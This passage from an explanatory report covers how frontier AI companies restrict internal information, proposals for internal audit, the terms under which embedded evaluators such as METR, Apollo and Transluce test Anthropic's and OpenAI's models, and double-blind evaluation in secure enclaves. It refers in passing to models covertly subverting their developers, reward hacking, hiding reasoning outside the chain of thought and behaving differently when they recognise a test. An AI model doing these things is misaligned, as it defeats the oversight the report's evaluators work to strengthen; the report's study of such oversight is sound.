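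It said that many of these measures were already in place, and its current policy shows that staff have different levels of clearance. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, while everyone with regular clearance receives a version with minimal redactions.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends protections against theft by insiders, which may include background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams. For models that greatly accelerate AI research, it suggests measures to prevent anyone from getting access alone. It does not explain how the company divides information between projects.

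### What the restrictions gain and cost

The main reason to restrict access is that employees cannot leak or sell what they never had. Restricting access may also limit the harm that AI systems can do from inside a company. Anthropic suggests that a strong safety argument for models with extensive access to sensitive assets will probably include dividing up a company's systems, so that a model has fewer opportunities for sabotage. At a higher level of capability, it recommends controls that even the chief executive could not bypass.

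There is little public evidence that these measures have prevented thefts, perhaps because companies rarely announce failed attempts. SiliconANGLE links OpenAI's tighter security to DeepSeek, a Chinese company accused of training its R1 model on data from ChatGPT. This technique, called distillation, uses a model's answers, which anyone with an ordinary account can collect, so secrecy between OpenAI's teams would have done little to stop it. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it was investing heavily in security, and insisted that no specific breach had prompted the measures.

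The effect on employees is better documented. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." Some staff had found it almost impossible to work under the rules, and OpenAI has since refined them. This shows that staff were frustrated, but not that an evaluation failed. Secrecy could still harm evaluations, because the information about training techniques that Anthropic planned to restrict includes facts its evaluators need, such as whether the company penalised deceptive-looking reasoning.

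Restricting information also makes it harder for colleagues to find mistakes. A summary like those OpenAI offers its employees may give the conclusion and the scores but leave out how the testers prompted the model or which attempts they discarded. Anthropic makes mistakes easier to find by circulating the complete report more widely, and it expects the employees who read it to raise concerns if the public version hides too much. Any of the two hundred readers could also leak the report, a risk Anthropic has evidently accepted. A company could reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny by giving its evaluators access across projects while limiting most other employees to their own projects.

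### Proposals for internal audit

Banks and many other large companies have an internal audit department, which checks how well the company manages its risks. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board, usually through its audit committee, so the executives whose work they examine have less power over them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that AI companies should set up such departments. He thought auditors could find weaknesses in risk management, give the board more accurate information about risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

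Without repeating every test, the auditors could compare the testers' original results with the report the chief executive received, and check whether anyone had changed a threshold after seeing the scores.

In a similar arrangement, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review does not assess whether the company's decisions were right, so it could confirm that the chief executive received the criticism of a risk report, but not that the criticism deserved a different response.

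Internal auditors could have a broader task, but they would need to understand the science, and the people who understand it best often work in the teams being audited. An annual audit would also have come too late to affect OpenAI's decisions about Astra in August. Auditors would need access to nearly every restricted project, which would make them attractive targets for spies, though giving a few auditors this access is less risky than giving it to everyone. They would also still work for the company, and its board could ignore them.

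A company could go further and move testing away from the teams that build and sell its models. This would protect testers from managers with a launch date to meet, but it could also cut them off from the engineers who know how a model works. OpenAI says it starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, which is easier when testers and engineers talk every day. Internal audit seems the better first step, because it keeps testers and engineers in contact and gives the board its own source of information. An audit would help more with findings that someone has delayed or softened than with honest disagreement about what a result means.

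### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can compare versions of the frameworks, which is how they know that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. They can also see whether a promised report appears on time. Anthropic has committed to disclosing every redaction in its public risk reports, so readers should at least know where something is missing. Outside reviewers can sometimes test the reasoning behind a report, as METR did in May 2026.

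OpenAI also cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations of its security measures, in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. These evaluations can support OpenAI's claims about protecting data, but they are not designed to check whether safety evaluators had the information they needed.

Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for most of the rest. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it had "multiple teams" working on safety, but gave no breakdown or headcount. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave it a zero for disclosing how it divides computing power among its teams, so outsiders cannot tell whether its evaluators have enough to test a model thoroughly. OpenAI also confirmed to the institute that it has the final say over what appears in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of new models. There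 is no public record of how often the Safety Advisory Group has advised against a release, or of how OpenAI's leaders responded.

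## What do evaluators placed inside a company see, and what may they publish?

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, and embedded evaluators are the industry's newest way of giving outsiders access to it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as people with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions behind it and talk directly to staff. Anthropic added that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore each agreed their own terms with the evaluators they chose, and those terms differ greatly.

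### How much access is enough?

In January 2026, months before either company promised to admit embedded evaluators, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed a common vocabulary for access. They separate three things that an evaluator can have more or less of. Model access is black-box, grey-box or white-box. Model information includes facts about the training data, the safeguards and the company's own test results. Evaluation time runs from none at all before release to more than 20 working days. They then define three access levels:

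- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. It might be enough for a minor update, or for a new model that poses little risk.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last one.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a model with a step-change in abilities, or a case where the decision to release depends on the results.

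The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, in that order. On their reading, a company could follow best practice by letting evaluators send questions to the model while telling them very little about it.

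More access mainly helps evaluators avoid false negatives, where a model has a dangerous ability that the tests miss. It can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators with enough time can rerun a test that gave a surprising result and look for mistakes. Evaluators have often had little time. For example, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

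Even AL3 access may reveal little about how a company uses a model internally. In a later paper on this problem, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators inside a company need access to its infrastructure, its documents and its people. Infrastructure includes monitoring systems and training environments, and access to people can mean interviews, meetings or messaging channels. At a minimum, they want evaluators to examine how the company monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as their developers intend at every stage of their lifecycle.

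The phrase "employee-like access" doesn't specify which employee. Under OpenAI's information tenting, for example, an ordinary engineer could access only the projects they had clearance for. Charnock and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers. They think the company should provide anything more an evaluator asks for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the evaluator.

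They also recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, because models and safeguards change quickly. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter and keep editorial control over it. The company would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and the evaluators would tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. A senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

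The first embedded assessments fell far short of this. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. That summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

### The argument over editorial control

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks that followed told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October, at least in its talks with some evaluators.

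The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. To prevent this, the negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic told Reuters it was inaccurate to describe all of its discussions as an attempt to gain significant control over publications. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

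These replies dispute how much control the companies wanted but confirm that both wanted some. OpenAI's distinction between approving a report and redacting it depends on how broadly the company defines confidential information. Under one of its published agreements, every output of an unreleased model is confidential, which would cover much of what an embedded evaluator is likely to collect.

OpenAI had not always followed the practice it described to Reuters. METR and Redwood also tested its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, under an agreement that did not let them independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

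A company can also change a report without removing any facts. OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian article based on Reuters' reporting. The researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same. But the need to protect confidential information cannot justify changing a report's tone, because tone is not a trade secret. By the time the article was published, more than 200 researchers had signed an open letter demanding fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

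### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this information to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic hopes the evaluators will come to understand its systems almost as well as it does.

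Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, according to Reuters. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact their reports. Third-tier evaluators have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

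So far METR is the only organisation in the third tier. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Charnock and colleagues recommended a similar comparison in their paper on embedded assessments.

METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Withholding customer data protects people who never agreed to let METR read their conversations, but it makes it harder to check how often people misuse Claude. Legal privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. If lawyers led an investigation into an incident, some of the records might be privileged, and METR would have to piece together what happened from other evidence.

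Architecture may matter most for judging the models. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, and that safeguard would weaken if a new architecture let the model do more of its reasoning outside the written text. METR could look for signs of such a change in the model's behaviour, but the change would be easier to see in the design.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. For example, METR could write that Anthropic had cut a measurement, that the cut seemed unjustified, and that readers should trust a particular conclusion less. The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that the company will not be able to silence the evaluators, which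 is true of their conclusions but not of all their evidence.

When METR reported on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

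SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Starting with limited access is a reasonable way to find out whether an evaluator can keep a secret. But because Anthropic decides whether SecureBio moves up a tier, SecureBio might be reluctant to criticize it harshly. Anthropic could reduce this worry by publishing what an evaluator must do to move up.

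### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, each of which has its own assignment. OpenAI offers them access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) among these resources.

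**Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. It is investigating subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and attacks by red teamers do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
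- If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised to give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, and records of when staff intervened in training. The intervention records could be very useful because they might show whether OpenAI had penalised reasoning that looked deceptive. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detection. Each report will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

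**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is examining the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of any of the four agreements. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can also use some of their own tools and tests.

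Transluce's access is strong on some parts of the January taxonomy and weak on others. Six weeks is about 30 working days before subtracting holidays, which puts it in the longest category, and few outsiders have seen a company's private tests. But Charnock and colleagues classify access to outputs as black-box even when it includes the chain of thought, and Transluce's terms don't mention access to weights or internal computations. This matters less for judging the quality of OpenAI's tests, which is Transluce's main task, than it would if Transluce had to decide for itself whether a model was hiding something.

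OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results influence the decision to release a model. Outsiders currently know little about that part of OpenAI's process.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can question checkpoints from that run, read transcripts from training and testing, and see what the monitoring systems flagged. METR sets its own priorities within these limits. It has also tentatively agreed with OpenAI to reassess the monitoring system, but they have not settled the scope.

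METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it look across the company and decide where the risks might be, while its agreement with OpenAI lets it choose its questions but limits them to a single training run. If the model behaved unusually well during that run, METR could report that accurately without learning much about OpenAI's other models.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside an AI model. Its researchers will use the company's software to monitor training, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct them. Goodfire probably has the deepest view of the models themselves, since interpretability normally requires white-box access. It also seems to have the weakest role as a public check, because OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will publish some findings during the collaboration.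 thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, which is a fair description of an evaluator that helps to fix the system it studies. That work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public would not learn from it how safe they are.

### What Apollo may repeat

Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's equipment. They may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, and must keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So an employee who wants to report a concern without telling a manager would have difficulty raising it with Apollo.

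Before Apollo can publish something it learned in an approved conversation, it must either establish the fact independently or obtain a company attestation, in which OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that one team trained a model to avoid sounding deceptive. Apollo can search the training records for proof. If it finds none, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

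A good argument for this procedure is that employees sometimes misremember or know only part of the story, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. But the procedure also lets OpenAI keep an embarrassing fact out of the report if Apollo cannot prove it from documents. A reader would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but probably not whether it was trivial or alarming. Apollo might hint at this by explaining which conclusion the refusal affected.

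OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo considered this meta-transparency essential to the agreement.

Transluce has similar protection. It can report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its work. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. However, Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if the worst behaviour appeared in one of them.

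Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company, and can then appeal to the company's executives and the committee. As a last step, it may approach the committee directly. Hearing from Transluce directly gives board members information that could otherwise reach them only through the executives they oversee. The public can't know what they do with it unless the committee chooses to explain.

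OpenAI's rules for embedded evaluators also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the time between a finding and its publication. A cooling-off period restricts evaluators' activities after an assessment, such as taking a job with a competitor. This protects trade secrets, but few people have the skills for this work, and a long restriction could deter some of them.

A delay before publication gives a company time to fix what the evaluators found. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI included such a delay among seven principles it published in September. A delay makes sense for a security hole, but it is harder to justify for a finding about a model's motives or a company's broken promise, because there may be nothing to patch and no attacker who would benefit from the news.

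### The two arrangements side by side

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Varies by evaluator; each sees selected models, training runs or records relevant to its assignment |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic's general description of embedded evaluation includes speaking directly to employees | Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised staff, and needs an attestation or independent proof to publish what they say |
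| Publication | METR needs no approval, and Anthropic has no veto over its findings | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models; Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can contest them publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain how these affect their conclusions |
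| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's September commitment | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce; METR's first assignment covers one training run |
| Dispute resolution | METR can take disagreements over redactions to the public | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and a board committee |

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its view of what evaluators need. It proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

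OpenAI's terms are the most open. They let Transluce list every refused request, which is especially useful because it shows readers what the evaluators could not examine. Anthropic's terms let METR contest redactions in public, and METR has a strong position inside the company, so it should have fewer refusals to report.

OpenAI does worst on private interviews. Apollo's conversations are hardly private if OpenAI chooses who can take part, requires a record and must be told about unplanned contacts. METR is probably better placed at Anthropic, where embedded evaluators are supposed to speak directly to employees. But employees interviewed in the company's offices may not feel that the conversation is private, even when the rules allow private interviews.

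Neither arrangement has existed long enough to show how promptly the evaluators can publish. Anthropic has no veto, which removes one cause of delay, but redactions can take time. At OpenAI, the evaluators must also give the company time to read their reports and respond. A fixed reporting schedule would help, such as the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

In October METR also described a broader assessment of whether a developer's AI systems are misaligned. According to Mother Jones, METR said that people running independent experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the company's training code, as an employee studying similar questions. METR also wanted to study incidents inside companies and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had given METR a narrower assignment than this.

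Anthropic comes much closer to what METR asked for, though it withholds the architecture. OpenAI gives outsiders useful evidence on several specific questions, but none of its four evaluators is free to search the whole company for problems. None of their assignments directly covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules either, a gap that thezvi considered important. Anthropic includes this among the things embedded evaluators should check.

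### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers thought the November agreements fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assignments were very narrow and only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other about their work. Von Arx thought talking to employees was important because they can point out what evaluators have missed.

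The lack of Slack access seriously limits anyone trying to understand the company's decisions, because formal documents generally record what people agreed, while messages may show who objected and why. It matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know whether a monitoring system catches bad behaviour. Full access would also expose a great deal of private and irrelevant conversation, so a company might reasonably offer access only to selected channels, though OpenAI has not announced even that.

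Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements to their access in the week he left. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already made that promise. The three had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, so they knew a good deal about the subject, but they also had a personal dispute with the company.

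OpenAI's head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, responded that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they were the most important for checking safety claims. OpenAI told NPR in a statement that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. The company also pointed out that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it had a process for confirming what they learned informally.

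The November terms are much narrower than what Altman promised. The lack of standards doesn't explain the gap, especially since Anthropic had already given METR broader access a month earlier. Some of the best evidence of the gap comes from Transluce, which had every reason to keep a good relationship with OpenAI but still wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can fairly say that the program is a first attempt, and the planned second assessment with Transluce gives some support to its claim that access will grow. OpenAI presented the program as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that calls for independent assessments, and the terms may satisfy that agreement.

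### Apollo's complaint

In early December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the agreements, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI was not providing the promised access. According to Infobae's summary of a TechCrunch report, Meinke accused OpenAI of treating Apollo's entire assignment as covering only the reinforcement learning part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this restriction would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their developers' intentions.

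Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the company's decisions during the talks.

Chen confirmed that the run used more computing power than any reinforcement learning run OpenAI had carried out before. This makes it important to study, but it doesn't answer Meinke's objection. Apollo's first claim is that training did not give the model an incentive for subversion, and such an incentive could arise in any of the several stages of training. Finding that OpenAI had rewarded deception in one stage would disprove the claim, but confirming it would require evidence from every stage. The third claim,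 about how models behaved when OpenAI used them internally, requires records from outside training.

In a memo, Nightingale similarly judged that the access was narrower than OpenAI had announced and insufficient for what Apollo was supposed to verify. It expected that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the argument, because neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement it considers inaccurate. Chen's reply leaves open whether OpenAI will extend the access later. Apollo's four claims were always going to be assessed in two stages, so some of the missing evidence may belong to the second. Apollo could make the dispute much easier to judge by publishing a list of what it asked for and received, as Transluce plans to do.

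Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work will matter a great deal if Nightingale is correct. A report that only called the evidence inconclusive could leave readers thinking that Apollo had searched thoroughly and found nothing. If the report also explained that Apollo had seen only one stage of training, readers would know that it had not examined the others. No date for Apollo's final report had been announced when Infobae covered the dispute.

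## Can a model be tested without either side showing its secrets?

Anthropic and OpenAI show embedded evaluators confidential material and rely mainly on contracts to stop them from passing it on. For some tests, the two sides can avoid showing each other their secrets. They put the model and the test questions into a sealed part of a computer that neither can look into, and take out only the results. In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced that they had done this with a commercial model whose weights are secret.

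The method is meant to solve the mutual privacy problem. Google has long used contracts and rules against logging to keep evaluators' questions confidential, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). But these measures give little protection against accidents. If an engineer forgets to switch off a log, the questions may end up in the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

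Evaluators could avoid this risk by running the model on their own computers, but then the company would have to hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights for this purpose.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. It protects customers who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust. The company might read their data, or run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results.

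The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The key stays inside dedicated hardware, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician who removed the memory and examined it would find only scrambled data.

To show which program is running, the chip provides a hardware attestation, a signed proof that the enclave is running exactly the agreed program. This relies on a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, a change of one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The attestation works as follows:

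- As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software before running it.
- The chip signs the hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.
- The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.
- The user compares the hashes with those of the expected software and sends data only if they all match. The user also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

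A matching hash gives users little assurance if they don't know what the program does. A chip could correctly certify a program that copies all the user's data to a stranger. Users therefore need to be able to inspect the program, and it must lack the usual ways of getting data out, such as remote login. Ideally, anyone could also rebuild it from public source code and get an identical file, which would link the hash to code that people have read.

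Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which issues the certificates and writes the lowest layers of software without publishing the code. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the cloud company would have to collude to defeat the protection. That holds only if the hardware has no exploitable flaws. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves, for instance by using side channels, which are clues such as how long a calculation takes. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, found in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that confidential computing, the general name for this technology, has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but is still valuable as an additional layer of defence. The lack of certifications could be a serious obstacle for governments that want to put state secrets into an enclave.

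### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

An enclave usually protects one customer from a cloud company. In a double-blind evaluation, it must also protect its two users from each other. The classic version of this puzzle is the "millionaires' problem", which the computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced in 1982. Two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. With an enclave, they can agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check the attestation, enter their bank balances and receive only the answer.

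The millionaires can read the whole program, but AI companies and evaluators each have code they may want to hide. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a procedure that allows for this:

1. The company and the evaluator agree on the test and on who will receive the results. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This side can turn the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides request a hardware attestation and check it.
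3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can provide a mock version of its model or test. The other side uses this to write and correct its own code.
4. The company sends its weights and the code that runs the model into the enclave through an encrypted connection. The evaluator does the same with its questions and testing code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Either may hide parts of its code, but software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list.
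6. The enclave runs the test after both sides have approved it, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The approved list works because even a very secret program consists of ordinary operations. A company may want to hide how it arranges the calculations inside its model, but each one is a step such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. If the hidden code can use only approved steps, and none of them can send data over a network, the evaluator can know that the code cannot send the evaluator's questions to the company without knowing what the code calculates.

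### The trials

Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tried a version of this in 2024 without using any secret material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential questions. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the approvals, and the test ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud.

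The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives the running time only as "under two hours". Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took just 1 minute and 11 seconds. Most of the 28 minutes was spent agreeing what to run, and organisations with real secrets at stake would probably take far longer.

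The trial showed that a government body and a company could jointly approve and run a test, but it could not show that either would trust the system with anything valuable. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture. This was harmless with GPT-2, but most companies would not accept it for their own models.

The 2026 pilots used real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched that January, ran the first test. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions, which were held in reserve and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private questions, designed to draw out content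 that would be harmful in Singapore.

Neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, but the partners published no safety score for Gemini, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. The public therefore learned that the method could work, but not how safely the model had behaved. Google also risked less than it would have with its best model, because Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family and had been generally available for more than a year.

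AVERI still had to trust Google more than it would have under the full design. Some of Gemini's code uses Google's private methods, and removing them would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or restrict all of it to an approved list. The enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders cannot rebuild the exact files because the process requires private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose these weaknesses and say that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

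Isaac and colleagues say that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report does not support a claim that strong. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the enclave, so the pilot did not rule out a determined attempt by Google to read the questions. It did protect the questions well against accidental inclusion in training data, which was one of its main purposes. A government with classified questions would have reason to demand code it could inspect and attestation that did not depend on the company under test.

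Even when the secrecy works perfectly, a company that can't see which questions its model answered badly will find it harder to correct the fault. The AI Security Institute and OpenAI made ChatGPT Agent safer by exchanging such details every week. Evaluators could show the company some of the failed questions after a test, but they would then have to replace those questions.

Larger models will be harder to test this way. Flash-Lite ran on a single NVIDIA chip, while the largest models need many chips spread over several machines. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could reveal proprietary information about a model. Some AI chips also don't support the technology. Google's TPU chips did not at the time of an industry workshop in October 2025, according to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

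The computing overhead is less than 5% by NVIDIA's measurements. Trask, Messing and colleagues think the main bottleneck is legal agreements, code review and coordination between people. They hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as easy as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser.

### The glass-box proposal

The Google pilots gave evaluators the model's answers but no view of its internal computations. Answers alone may not be enough if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) had also argued that evaluators must examine a model's internals to find hidden risks. Charnock and colleagues give the use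 of privacy-preserving tools as one circumstance in which white-box access might be suitable.

A 2026 proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, describes a "glass-box" system for providing this access. The model stays in a secure enclave. Evaluators study it through a standard interface, which offers certain measurements of the model's computations but never the raw parameters. A controlled exit limits what they can take away. The proposal includes three ways of setting up the system that divide trust differently between the parties, in the hope that more companies will agree to take part.

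Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has described a very similar system. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, it would let evaluators use four techniques:

- **Activation capture** copies the numbers that the model calculates in each layer as it processes text.
- **Representation steering** changes those numbers while the model is running. An evaluator might use it to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.
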